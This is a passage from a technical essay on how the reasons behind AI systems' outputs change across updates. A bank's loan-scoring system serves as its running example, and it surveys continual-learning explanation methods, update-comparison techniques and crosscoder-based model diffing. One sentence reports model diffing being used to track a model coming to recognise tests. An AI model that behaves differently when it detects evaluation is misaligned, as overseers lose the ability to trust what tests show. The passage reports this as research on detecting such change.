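Here *L_task* is the ordinary loss, *S*(*x*) is the current map for image *x*, and *S_ref*(*x*) is the stored one. The second term adds up the absolute differences between the maps, which penalizes the network for changing its reasons for an old answer. For one common network, a map takes up only 196 bytes. On a standard set of photographs, adding the penalty to various continual-learning methods improved accuracy by 2% to 4% on average.

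This works well only if the reasons behind the network's output were good when the software stored the map. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) point out in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* that if the network recognised a bird by the leaves behind it, the stored map highlights the leaves, and the penalty discourages the network from switching to the bird. They call this a self-referential drift loop, because the network's earlier reasons become the standard for its later ones. If the bank had started storing attributions in September, it would have been training the system to keep relying on the shipyard.

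### Taking the reasons from outside the model

Elisha and colleagues propose a method called C³L, which gets its targets from other models before training:

1. A language model lists visual features that distinguish each class of images, such as "curved beak" for a species of bird.
2. A segmentation model, which finds the parts of an image that match a phrase, marks those features in each stored image. Together they form a mask *M*, which is 1 on the marked areas and 0 elsewhere.
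3. During training, an attribution method traces the network's score for the correct class back to the pixels, which gives a relevance map *S*.
4. The training process adjusts the network to increase the relevance inside the mask.

An optional filter removes features that the segmentation model can find in fewer than 15% of a class's images. The full loss is

L = L_task + λ_c · L_concept + λ_s · L_stab

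L_concept = average BCE(S ⊙ M, M)

L_stab = average [1 − cos(S ⊙ B, S_ref ⊙ B)]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two maps point by point, *B* = 1 − *M* is the background, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of mismatch, and here it is high when relevance inside the mask is low. The BCE term ignores the background, where both maps are zero.

The last term compares the relevance of the background with a map stored earlier. The cosine is 1 if the two have the same pattern, even if their strengths differ. If the relevance of two patches of background falls from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, there is no penalty, but if it becomes 2 and 4, the penalty is 0.2. Background relevance can therefore shrink, but it can't easily shift to new coincidental features. Elisha and colleagues chose not to suppress the background completely because it may contain useful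 context or features that the language model failed to list.

They expect the background's relevance to shrink anyway. The relevance of all pixels adds up to roughly the network's score for the class, so if the beak gets more, less is left for the leaves. They call this crowding out and checked it on the first of ten groups of bird species. The share of relevance in the marked regions rose from 52% after the first task to 72% after the tenth, while the background's share fell from 46% to 28%. The background map still comes from the network itself, though, and they concede that misleading cues present when the software stored the map weaken but don't disappear.

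The main experiments compared C³L with about twenty other methods on five sets of images. These are accuracies after the last of ten tasks for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on three of the sets. Every method except the last had 1,000 stored images:

| Method | Birds (CUB) | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | Unusual poses and backgrounds (ObjectNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 64.3% | 63.4% | 57.8% |
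| Stored saliency maps | 72.2% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Stored maps, with C³L's attribution method | 73.3% | 71.2% | 66.2% |
| C³L | 79.7% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| All classes learned together | 83.0% | 76.3% | 73.4% |

The third row shows that C³L's advantage doesn't come mainly from its attribution method. The advantage doesn't depend on the language and segmentation models either. When Elisha and colleagues used the dataset's own masks of object parts, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 51.3% for stored saliency maps. But the rival methods still lacked the information in these masks.

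So the results are better evidence that outside information about reasons helps than that stored maps do harm. In the table, stored maps beat plain replay by about seven or eight points, even though some of them presumably highlighted the wrong things. The formula implies the loop, but no experiment put a known error into the stored maps to measure how long the penalty would preserve it.

C³L's maps matched the outlines of birds better than its rivals' maps did. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly to be expected, because C³L trains relevance to fall on the object. To treat all methods alike, they drew every map in this comparison with the same attribution method, a different one from that used to train C³L. Tests with misleading cues are more informative. When they added noise mainly to the images of one class, so that noise became a clue to that class, C³L reached 64.2%,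 compared with 31.5% for stored saliency maps and 51.4% for the better of two methods designed to resist such cues. On photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone can mislead a network, the corresponding figures were 60.5%, 38.7% and 58.1%.

Another test is closer to the shipyard problem because the conditions changed after training. They fine-tuned networks on 2,500 ordinary photographs and tested them on unusual ones from ObjectNet. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 36.9% with C³L but stayed at about 21.6% with stored maps. The test used one round of training rather than a series of tasks, but it suggests that better reasons can matter a great deal when conditions change.

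### When the reasons are part of the model

A model that is interpretable by construction might avoid these problems. *ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) tested one that learns continually. The model compares patches of an image with prototypes, which are learned examples of parts such as a wing, and adds up the similarities to score each species. An explanation such as "this wing looks like that one" therefore describes an actual step in the computation.

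The reasons can still drift. Learning new species changes how the network represents every patch, so a prototype that used to respond to wings may start responding to branches. Rymarczyk and colleagues call this interpretability concept drift (it has nothing to do with concept drift in the world) and define it as

ICD = average |sim(p_old, z) − sim(p_new, z)|

where *p_old* and *p_new* are the same prototype before and after a task, *z* is a patch, and *sim* is their similarity. ICICLE penalises such changes only in the patches that most resemble an old prototype, leaving the network freer to change elsewhere. It needs a copy of the previous model but no old images.

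The measure was the overlap between the area a prototype highlighted when the model first learned it and the area it highlighted after later tasks, with 1 meaning no change. The overlap averaged 0.73 for ICICLE, 0.15 for ordinary training, and between 0.19 and 0.33 for three standard methods for reducing forgetting.

Freezing the shared part of the network preserved the prototypes even better, but it made learning harder. When bird species were split into four groups and the model was told which group each bird came from, the frozen network classified 81% of the first group correctly and 46% to 52% of the later ones. ICICLE classified 52% of the first group correctly and 66% to 72% of the others. ICICLE also gave up some accuracy for readability, averaging 65% over the four groups, compared with 78% for PASS, a method without readable prototypes. With twenty smaller groups, the gap was only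 about two percentage points.

An interpretable model therefore makes drift easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Its explanation is faithful at any moment, and someone who compared last month's prototypes with this month's could notice that the one that used to show a wing now shows a branch.

### Comparison with a model that learned everything at once

A comparison of a model with its earlier self can't show whether its reasons were good in the first place. Cossu and colleagues use a different standard in CLEX, their protocol for evaluating explanations in continual learning. They train a second model of the same design on all the data at once and explain both models' answers with the same attribution method. Their first measure of explanation drift is

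ED = (1/K) · (Σ max(0, Sᵢ) − Σ max(0, Jᵢ))²

*K* is the number of inputs, *Sᵢ* is the attribution of input *i* in the continually trained model, and *Jᵢ* is its attribution in the reference model. Negative attributions count as zero.

In most of their tests, replay brought explanations closer to those of the reference model, although its purpose is only to preserve accuracy. Four kinds of network trained with replay to recognise spoken words all reached 90% to 94% accuracy, but their explanations drifted by very different amounts. For one class, the drift measured with a version of SHAP was 0.0003, 0.02, 0.35 and 0.82. The network with the most drift was an LSTM, which learns how to carry information from one moment of a recording to the next. The two with the least drift leave that part of the network untrained, at random values.

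This measure compares only totals, so it can miss the change that matters to the officer. If income contributes 8 points and the employer 2 in one model, and income contributes 2 and the employer 8 in the other, the measured drift is zero. Cossu and colleagues' second measure compares small neighbourhoods of the input. The LSTM again had the most drift, at 0.52 compared with 0.08 to 0.24 for the others.

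They treat the reference model's explanation as correct, which is a strong assumption. A loan model trained on all the bank's files at once might rely on the shipyard too. They acknowledge that two equally accurate models can have different reasons even without continual learning. Training a second reference model would show how much of the measured drift is this ordinary variation.

### Drift in the model or in the method

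All these measurements depend on attribution methods, which can be unstable themselves. In CLEX's tests on small photographs, replay cut the drift for one class from 128.5 to 0.01 when measured with SHAP, but nearly doubled it, from 45.9 to 85.8, when measured with another method, DeepLIFT. Anyone using only one method would have missed this disagreement and might have been too confident about the effect of replay.

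A definition can also produce a result by itself. Dhayalkar looked for the training round when explanations stabilise, defined as the first round where the average of its drift and the next round's is no higher than the median drift for the whole run. This was round three in every run. But five rounds give only four drift values, and if these fall steadily, their median is the average of the middle two, which belong to rounds three and four. The result is then always round three, whatever the model has learned.

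The bank can test this more directly by copying the application, replacing the shipyard with another employer, and running the copy through both versions. If June's score stays at 72 and September's falls to 60, September's version relies on the employer in a way that June's didn't, whatever SHAP reports. This test works for changes someone already suspects. To find others, the bank would still need attributions, preferably from two methods, and it should first repeat them on a single version to see how much they vary when the model hasn't changed.

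### When reasons ought to change

If interest rates double and debts that borrowers could manage last year now lead to defaults, the score should rely more on debts than before. It should also rely less on job tenure once the system can read bank statements. A penalty for changing the reasons behind a score would slow both improvements.

Research on networks' internal representations has found a similar drawback. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance. In the experiments in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), replay preserved performance on earlier tasks even though the representations kept drifting. Anchoring the old representations reduced the drift but made the networks worse at learning later tasks. This is indirect evidence about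 the reasons for advice, because a network could encode steady income differently and still use it in the same way.

ICICLE's results also favour a loose constraint. Keeping all the network's features close to their old values gave an average accuracy of 51%, compared with 56% for the penalty that protected only similarity to the prototypes. Some constraint did improve accuracy in these experiments and in those on saliency maps. But the old reasons in these benchmarks never became outdated, because a bird has the same beak from one task to the next. A lender can't assume that its old reasons will still hold in a recession.

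To judge a changed reason, the bank should look at the cases where the old and new versions disagree. In the test on past loans, they disagreed on 40, and each was right on half, so nothing suggests that relying on the shipyard was an improvement. If the September version had been right on 35, the bank would have some grounds for keeping it. The bank should still check loans from other towns and earlier years, because the pattern could be a coincidence that lasts only while the shipyard is hiring.

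So it makes more sense for a bank to treat explanation drift as a warning sign than to forbid it. After every update, the bank could explain the same few hundred past applications and have someone investigate large changes, using methods that describe how two versions of the system differ.

### Concepts chosen in advance

C³L avoids copying the network's old mistakes, but it can introduce mistakes from the list of concepts. Elisha and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed features such as "graceful posture", which the segmentation model can't reliably locate, or "dark color", which it marks differently depending on the light. The segmentation model also tends to miss features that cover less than 2% of an image. The method tolerates many of these mistakes, since removing the filter lowered accuracy on the birds by only about one point in a test on a larger network.

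A useful feature that nobody lists is harder to deal with. A bank's list would probably include income, debts and late payments, but not the "tight but punctual" pattern that the officer had to learn to recognise. The more strictly training tied the score to the list, the less the system could use that pattern, even if it predicted repayment well.

The concepts on the list would be independent of the model's earlier errors, but they could still include a human prejudice, such as the belief that people who rent are unreliable. Training would then tie the score to renting, and the explanations would seem sensible to everyone who shared the prejudice.

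### From photographs to advice

Lending is easier than recognising birds in one respect, because an application form already has named fields and the bank doesn't need a segmentation model to find the applicant's debts. But a beak and the leaves behind it occupy different parts of a photograph, while the shipyard's name and the wage it pays are on the same line of a bank statement. Marking that line as relevant wouldn't show whether the system was using the name or the wage.

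The benchmarks also divide learning into separate tasks, and the correct answers are available immediately. But a bank's customers change gradually, and the bank waits months or years to learn who repays. Dhayalkar's experiments suggest that drift can be measured in text as well as images, but he used small classifiers and leaves open whether the results hold for larger models or models that write their answers. Elisha and colleagues tested only images and expect other kinds of data to need their own ways of finding concepts.

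A general assistant's reasons can also change without any training. Suppose the officer once remarked that shipyard workers always repay, and the assistant saved this as a note. It may keep recommending the same applicants, but now partly because of the note. A training penalty can't prevent this. The officer could delete the note and ask again about a shipyard worker with unsteady income, since the two reasons would lead to different advice in that case.

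## Explaining the change instead of the current state

An applicant who asks about his score of 66 may want to know why he scored 66, why his score rose from 58 in March to 66 in June when his documents stayed the same, or how the bank's scoring has changed in general. An ordinary explanation, such as a SHAP attribution, covers only the first question. To explain the rise, the bank has to compare two versions of the system on his application. To explain how the scoring has changed in general, it has to compare them on many applications, and what it finds may have nothing to do with him. For example, the update might mainly have lowered farmers' scores.

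The simplest way to explain the rise is to subtract one attribution from another, as the officer did when she compared the March and June shares for debts and income. *Delta-Audit* (2025) generalizes this to work with any technique for explaining single outputs.

*Delta-Audit* also proposes checking, among other things, whether such differences match the actual change in output and whether they hold under a different baseline. The baseline matters because SHAP's shares are relative to the average applicant. If the average score had risen from 60 to 62 by June, the June attributions would add up to 4 instead of 6, and the differences would account for only 6 of the 8 points. The other 2 would come from a general rise in scores, which an explanation should mention separately.

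### Why a list of disagreements is not enough

To find out what has changed in general, the bank could run both versions on past applications and list those on which the recommendations differ. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) call this a reasonable starting point but see two problems with it. After a small update, the list may be short and have no pattern anyone could describe. And two versions can make the same recommendation for different reasons, as they did for the shipyard worker. His application would not be on the list, although the change in the system's reasons could matter a great deal to him later.

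They expect this to be common because of what an update usually is. They define model adaptation as finding

h′ = arg min θ(h, h′), subject to h′(xᵢ) ≈ yᵢ for every new case *i*

Here *h* is the old model, *h*′ is the new one, and θ measures how much they differ. The developer looks for the model closest to the old one that gets the new cases right. Such a model will agree with its predecessor on most test cases, so a list of disagreements leaves out most of the cases where its reasoning may have changed.

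Instead, they compare counterfactuals. They take cases that both versions get right, work out what change to the input would have reversed each version's decision, and report how the two changes differ. They measure the difference by the distance between the counterfactuals or the angle between the changes. They point out that the angle is often more informative, because it is more interesting if a person would have to change something different than if he would have to change the same thing slightly more.

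### A case with two features

Suppose a model judges applications by income and savings alone, each measured in units above or below a reference level. It multiplies each figure by a weight and approves the application if the sum is positive. The weights on income and savings are (1, 0) before an update and (0.6, 0.8) after it. For an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1, the sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2 under the old version and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 under the new one. Both versions approve him by the same margin.

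For a linear model whose weight vector *w* has length 1, the closest counterfactual of an input *x* is

x′ = x − (w · x) w

This is the nearest point on the boundary between approval and rejection, so the slightest further step reverses the decision.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum for the input (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Closest counterfactual | (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
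| Required change | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) |

Both changes have length 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is (2 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6) / (2 × 2) = 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine between the weight vectors is also 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Artelt and colleagues prove that the two cosines are equal for linear models when both versions give the case the same label, which their method requires. Someone who can see only the counterfactuals can therefore work out how far the model's weight vector has turned.

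The officer learns from this that only a fall in income would have lost the applicant his approval under the old version, whereas savings now matter more than income. She could previously ignore the savings figure, but now she should check it. If his savings were really −2, the old version would still approve him and the new one would reject him. She might never have learned this from a list of disagreements, because the two versions would agree on every past applicant if all of them had positive figures for both income and savings.

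The comparison doesn't show her why savings came to matter. The cause could be new data or a new tool. The comparison also depends on the units, since measuring savings in hundreds of euros instead of thousands would change which counterfactual is closest.

They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the two counterfactuals, √8 · ‖x‖ · √(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. For this applicant the limit is 4 and the actual distance is about 1.8. So a very small change in a linear model can't produce very different counterfactuals unless the applicant's figures are extreme.

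Most models aren't linear, but many are roughly linear in a small region around one case, so the comparison can still be informative there. The comparison is less dependable if a version has several equally good counterfactuals for the same person, because the search might pick a different one for each version even though either would work under both versions. Artelt and colleagues assume that each case has only one closest counterfactual, or that the software has a fixed way of choosing. The bank could also check that each version's counterfactual fails under the other before reporting a difference.

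### Finding the affected cases

Nobody could read a comparison for every past application, so the method includes a search for the cases that the update affected most. Each case gets an interest score, which is higher the more its counterfactuals differ between the versions. Finding exact counterfactuals for a complicated model can be slow, so the software can instead use the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. The score compares only directions, so the software doesn't need to calculate how far away the boundary is.

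The published formula for the score, 2 minus the cosine, gives 1 when nothing has changed, although Artelt and colleagues say the score should then be 0. Using 1 minus the cosine would fix this without changing the ranking of cases.

In four of their five experiments on explaining updates, the researchers knew or had arranged what changed in the data. In an artificial dataset, one feature was enough to separate two classes at first, but later a second was also needed. The counterfactuals changed mostly in that second feature, and this pattern was less noisy in the 10 most affected of the 200 test cases. For house prices, the researchers split the data by the level of nitrogen oxides in the air, trained a model on the cleaner areas, and then retrained it on all areas. The counterfactuals changed almost only in the level of nitrogen oxides.

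In a test on smartphone sensor data, the task changed from telling walking apart from climbing stairs to telling it apart from going down stairs. The counterfactuals changed mainly along one axis of the accelerometer and one of the gyroscope. This is plausible, but Artelt and colleagues note that they don't know the correct answer. In another test, on measurements of light reflected by coffee beans, models trained on different dates consistently treated only a few wavelengths differently.

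The last experiment, which used 1,000 German credit records, is the most relevant to the bank. The researchers trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under, then retrained it on all the applicants. The retrained tree rejected several people whom it would have approved if they had asked for a larger loan. An accuracy test might well have missed this, but a loan officer would immediately see that it makes no sense. When the researchers retrained the model with some counterfactuals added as extra training examples, labelled with the decisions they wanted, these cases almost disappeared.

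These experiments show that the comparison can recover a known change and reveal an unwanted one, but not whether it would help anyone understand an update better. Artelt and colleagues leave a user study to future work. The credit example suggests that the best time to explain an update is before its release, when the bank can still reject it. Bielefeld University's *EML4U* project studies whether new data make an update necessary and, if so, how to explain its likely effects.

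### Running estimates for models that learn continuously

If a system learned from every case as it arrived, the bank would have thousands of slightly different versions and no obvious pair to compare. In *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) instead keep a running estimate of how much the model relies on each feature. They build on a standard test called permutation importance. To measure a model's reliance on income, the test replaces each person's income with someone else's and measures how much the model's error increases.

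The incremental version does this once for each new case *t* and updates its estimate:

φₜ = (1 − α) · φₜ₋₁ + α · λₜ

Here λₜ is the increase in error on the new case, φₜ is the current estimate of the feature's importance, and α is a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. If φₜ is 0.10, λₜ is 0.50 and α is 0.01, the new estimate is 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.104.

A larger α makes the estimate react faster but also makes it noisier. The researchers found values between 0.001, which they call conservative, and 0.01, which they call reactive, reasonable in their experiments. If the importance of income suddenly changes, the estimate covers half the distance to the new value in 69 cases with α = 0.01 and in 693 with α = 0.001. But if single readings vary independently, their noise shrinks to about 7% of its original size with α = 0.01 and 2% with α = 0.001, so someone using the reactive setting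 will see more movements that are only noise.

A bank that handles ten applications each working day would take about a week to process 69 cases and more than three months to process 693. The real delay would be much longer, because the bank can't calculate an increase in error until it knows whether the borrowers repaid.

The method also needs suitable replacement values. If it drew incomes from all past applicants, it might combine today's applications with incomes from ten years ago and test the model on combinations that no longer occur. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore recommend favouring recent values when the inputs are changing. Halfway through an artificial stream of 20,000 loan applications, they switched the approval rule from one based on salary and age to one based on education and age. The running estimates quickly reflected the change.

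*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) applies the same smoothing to SAGE, which measures how much a model improves overall on a simple average guess and uses the Shapley value to divide that improvement among the features. The importances therefore add up to the total improvement. The paper compares this running estimate with SAGE recalculated repeatedly on the latest 1,000 cases. When the correct answers changed often, the mean squared error was 0.038 for the running estimate and 0.420 for the recalculated one, even though recalculation ran the model 20 times as often. A long window includes outdated cases, while a short one gives noisy results.

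They also ran the method on a well-known stream of Australian electricity prices, in which one input had no values for roughly the first 20,000 cases. Once values appeared, the model began to rely on that input. The running importances showed this change clearly, but a graph of the model's performance would not have.

Anyone reading such a graph needs to know how the software replaces missing features. In another artificial loan stream, applicants earned commission only if their salary was below a certain level. One variant of the software replaced commissions without regard to salary and rated commission as important, because the model had learned to use it. The other used only commissions that fitted the applicant's salary and gave commission almost no importance, because salary already contained the same information. If the bank switched between these variants, the officer could mistake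 the change in method for a change in the system.

A running measure of a feature's importance can also change when the model hasn't. If all new applicants have similar incomes, swapping their incomes hardly changes the model's error, so income will seem less important. Because these measures describe the system as a whole, the officer can't use them to tell one applicant why his score rose.

### Rules for where two versions differ

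A bank could also describe an update in terms of the people it affects. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, present a method called DeltaXplainer that does this in four steps:

1. Combine the data used to train the two versions.
2. Label each case according to whether the versions disagree on it.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these disagreements.
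4. Turn each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule.

On an artificial loan dataset with 10,000 cases, the method produced four rules, all about applicants with salaries above roughly 170,000. One covered 199 people with salaries in that range, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most about 130. The age limit is so high because the researchers had simulated a change in the world by shifting age, salary and education, which made some applicants impossibly old. The rules correctly identified the extreme values where the shift had its effect.

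The method works much better for large, concentrated changes than for subtle ones. These are average results over ten runs on electricity data:

| Change in the data | Smallest group allowed | Number of rules | Disagreements found | Flagged cases that were real disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift | 1 case | 45 | 84% | 86% |
| Abrupt shift | 2.5% of cases | 3.4 | 81% | 84% |
| Slight noise | 1 case | 62 | 39% | 39% |
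| Slight noise | 1% of cases | 2 | 25% | 52% |
| Shuffled values | 1 case | 550 | 51% | 55% |
| Shuffled values | 2.5% of cases | 12 | 51% | 59% |

After an abrupt shift, three or four rules describe the disagreements nearly as well as 45 do, but even 62 rules miss most of the disagreements that follow slight noise. The tree was still right about 93% of all cases, because the versions agreed on the great majority. A bank that judged its rules by overall accuracy would think they were much better than they are.

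A DeltaXplainer rule identifies where the versions disagree but not which way the decision changed, so the bank would have to add whether people in the group now do better or worse. The rules also can't cover cases where only the reasons changed, which is the problem Artelt and colleagues raise about lists of disagreements. Rida and colleagues measure readability by the number and length of the rules and plan to test the rules on people later.

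For the officer, rules may still be the most practical of these formats. With a rule such as "The new version decides differently about self-employed people under 30 with more than two loans", she can see which files to recheck. Comparing counterfactuals can then help her see what has changed for those people.

### When the change is in the data

Sometimes the system changed because its applicants or the economy changed, and the officer needs to hear about that first. Fabian Hinder and Barbara Hammer proposed a method for explaining such drift in 2020. It trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones and then explains the classifier. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the method has found no evidence of drift. Otherwise, a counterfactual shows what would make a new record look like an old one, such as a lower interest rate. The method also looks for records that illustrate the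 drift especially well, called characteristic samples.

The bank could include whether each borrower repaid. The classifier might then show that people with debt ratios between 35% and 40% used to repay and now often don't. This would give the man who sold his car a reason for the stricter limit, whereas comparing the two versions would only show that the limit had changed.

But Rida and colleagues point out that explaining the data isn't the same as explaining the system. The data can drift without any effect on the model, for example if nobody has retrained it yet. The model can also change while the data stay the same, because someone altered a setting or training started from different random numbers. The bank needs evidence that the new data caused the change before it cites them as the reason. One way is to retrain the old version without the new records and see whether the limit still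 changes.

### Comparing language models from the inside

The methods above work best on inputs with named fields, such as income. A general assistant reads and writes text, and an update could change its answers in many ways no one has thought to test. Researchers have therefore tried to compare the internal features of the old and new models, an approach called model diffing.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns a dictionary of features from these activations and describes each text using only a few of those features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a request for personal information. But dictionaries learned separately for two models don't match up, so it can be hard to tell whether feature 812 in one corresponds to feature 4,077 in the other.

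Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, address this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare tuned models with the model they started from. The crosscoder represents both models' activations for the same text with a few features, then reconstructs each model's activations from those features. Each feature has its own direction in each model. If its direction in the original model is almost zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model, which suggests that tuning introduced it.

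*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that this inference was often wrong and traced two errors to the L1 penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps the number of active features small. If a concept contributes only a little to the original model's activations, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also represent a concept with one feature in the tuned model and a combination of others in the original. Both errors make a concept that the two models share look new in the tuned model.

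The researchers fixed this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a technique that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. They then found features specific to the chat version for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request. They also checked that these features affected the model's behaviour.

If a supplier wrongly told the bank that tuning had given its assistant a new concept of risky borrowers, the officer might assume that the assistant's earlier advice had ignored them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of research on such features, warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

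A new feature may also appear because the text was new, not because the model changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 method that separates these causes by adapting a dictionary in stages. It starts with the original model on ordinary data, then uses the original model on the tuning data and the tuned model on ordinary data, and finally uses the tuned model on the tuning data. Only features that appear exclusively in the last combination are likely to come from tuning. The bank's table of four scores similarly separated the effects of new data and a new tool.

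Several papers from 2026 extend the method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model's own features and can compare models with different designs, which matters when a provider replaces a model entirely. It also notes that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how, during training, the model came to show signs of recognising tests. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) looks for features that changed when a language model learned to process images. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses narrow tuning on a single subject, which may often be what an adviser's monthly updates involve. It says existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that matter in such cases.

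Other researchers compare outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the scores each model gives to every possible next word or word fragment to rank the ones that best reveal what tuning changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) concludes that simpler methods, which ask a language model about the differences, can compete with feature-based methods. If that holds up, a bank could learn much of what it needs from the two versions' answers, which it can collect without access to the weights.

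Model diffing also misses changes outside the model, such as edited instructions, a saved note or a new tool. It explains changes in the model's general tendencies, so an officer would still need to run her own case through both versions to find out why the assistant's advice changed.

### A test with users

The studies of counterfactual comparison, running importances and difference rules all leave user tests to future work. Model diffing is still mainly a tool for researchers, and no published study seems to have tested whether its reports help the people a model advises. The best evidence comes from a simpler kind of explanation, in which people watch the old and new versions handle the same situation.

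In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed results from 280 people who trained a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software replaced it with whichever of several prepared agents best fitted their corrections. One group was told only that the agent had been updated. The others could reject the new version after watching both versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

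When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice in 72.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. It also made people more confident that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent, even though it often misled them about the agent's performance elsewhere.

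Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ reliably between the groups. A bank that asked its officers which kind of update report they preferred might therefore choose one that hides harmful updates.

The experiment differs from lending in several ways. Participants were not experts, the agents were simple, and the software knew the correct scoring rule when it picked the most revealing board. A bank could approximate this only with past loans whose outcomes it knows. Showing one extreme case could also mislead if an update is worse there but better nearly everywhere else, so the bank should say how common such cases are.

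### Too many changes to read about

Hatherley objects that frequent updates make update cards impractical, and this objection applies to all of these reports. A loan officer with twenty files to get through won't study a monthly comparison of 300 counterfactuals.

Most of these methods select what to report. Artelt and colleagues rank cases by how much their counterfactuals changed, and about a third of the smartphone cases showed the main changes more clearly than the full set did. DeltaXplainer can leave out groups below a chosen size. *Diff Mining* ranks words, and Solomon and colleagues pick a single contrasting situation. An earlier method by Muschalik and others calculates differences in importance only when a drift detector signals a change, so it produces nothing while the system is stable, but its explanations come late.

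Each way of selecting leaves something out, though. All four of DeltaXplainer's loan rules covered 2% of cases or fewer, so a minimum of 2.5% would have excluded them. If seasonal workers are 1% of a bank's applicants, an update could change how all of them are treated without appearing in a report limited to larger groups. The bank could set a lower minimum for groups that the officer regularly handles, or for those whose scores she has learned to accept without checking.

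Small changes can also add up. Suppose the bank reports a change only if it moves a typical score by at least 3 points, and the weight of savings increases enough each month to add 1 point. No monthly change would reach the threshold, but after a year the typical score would have moved by 12 points. The bank can avoid this by comparing the current version with the one it last explained to the officer, instead of last month's. She would then get a report after three months. She also wouldn't have to read about two updates that cancelled each other out while she was on holiday.

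## When the adviser and the user change each other

In March, a ski instructor applies for a loan and scores 61, four points below the threshold. The officer approves him anyway and types in her reason, as she has done for twelve other seasonal workers. The bank uses these corrections when it next retrains the system. In June, another ski instructor with almost identical figures scores 69. The officer takes this as evidence that she was right about seasonal workers.

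The higher score is weaker evidence than she thinks, because it comes partly from her own decisions. When a system and its user adapt to each other, the user's past reactions help cause the present advice, so a complete explanation has to include them. An attribution of "+6 for seasonal work" could be faithful to the June version without showing her where the six points came from. The bank would have to add something like "Without your 13 corrections, this applicant would have scored 63", a figure it can get by retraining the system without those corrections.

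Suppose the officer's yes-or-no judgements about seasonal workers are right 70% of the time, and a system trained only on repayments is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62). But a system that had learned only to reproduce her judgements would agree with her every time, and she would still be right only 70% of the time.

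People may become more confident in both situations. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants' certainty rose more when an AI's advice agreed with their initial judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their final decisions tended to match the AI's confidence. The average gap between the two was about half as wide when participants agreed with the AI's prediction as when they didn't.

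The officer's mistakes are also harder to discover when she overrules the system to reject someone, because her correction stays in the training data and there is no repayment record to contradict it. If she is wrongly suspicious of taxi drivers, for example, the system could learn to give them lower scores, which would then seem to justify her suspicion.

### Few studies follow both sides

In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and identified a direction of adaptation in 27. The AI adapted to people in eight, people adapted to the AI in twelve, and both adapted in seven. The other 23 used designs in which neither adapted. Only eleven of the 50 observed people beyond a single episode, although effects such as the officer's false confirmation take time to build up. The reviewers chose works to cover a range of mechanisms, so these proportions are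 only a rough guide to the field.

One of the seven mutual studies had people and a machine teach each other to classify messages. In another, an AI mediator drafted statements for a group, and both the statements and the group's positions changed over several rounds. Among the one-way studies, the reviewers highlight a finding that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode knowledge people had and the AI lacked. For example, a bank might lose the officer's knowledge of how ski resorts hire.

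In the review's example, a factory worker repeatedly waves a robot aside during handovers, and the robot's software treats this as a preference about pacing. Over some months, workers also learn where robots give way and start to depend on it. Treating an override as a preference makes sense for pacing, because the worker knows best how fast he wants to work. But an override in lending is partly a prediction that someone will repay, and that prediction can be wrong.

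Co-adaptation can also happen within conversations. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a chatbot asked for more when users gave short or evasive replies, and users learned when to let it lead and when to take over. One participant said seeing the chatbot's plan would make the conversation feel less random and help her plan her replies. She wanted to know how it was responding to her, which an explanation of a single reply wouldn't show.

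### How a small bias grows

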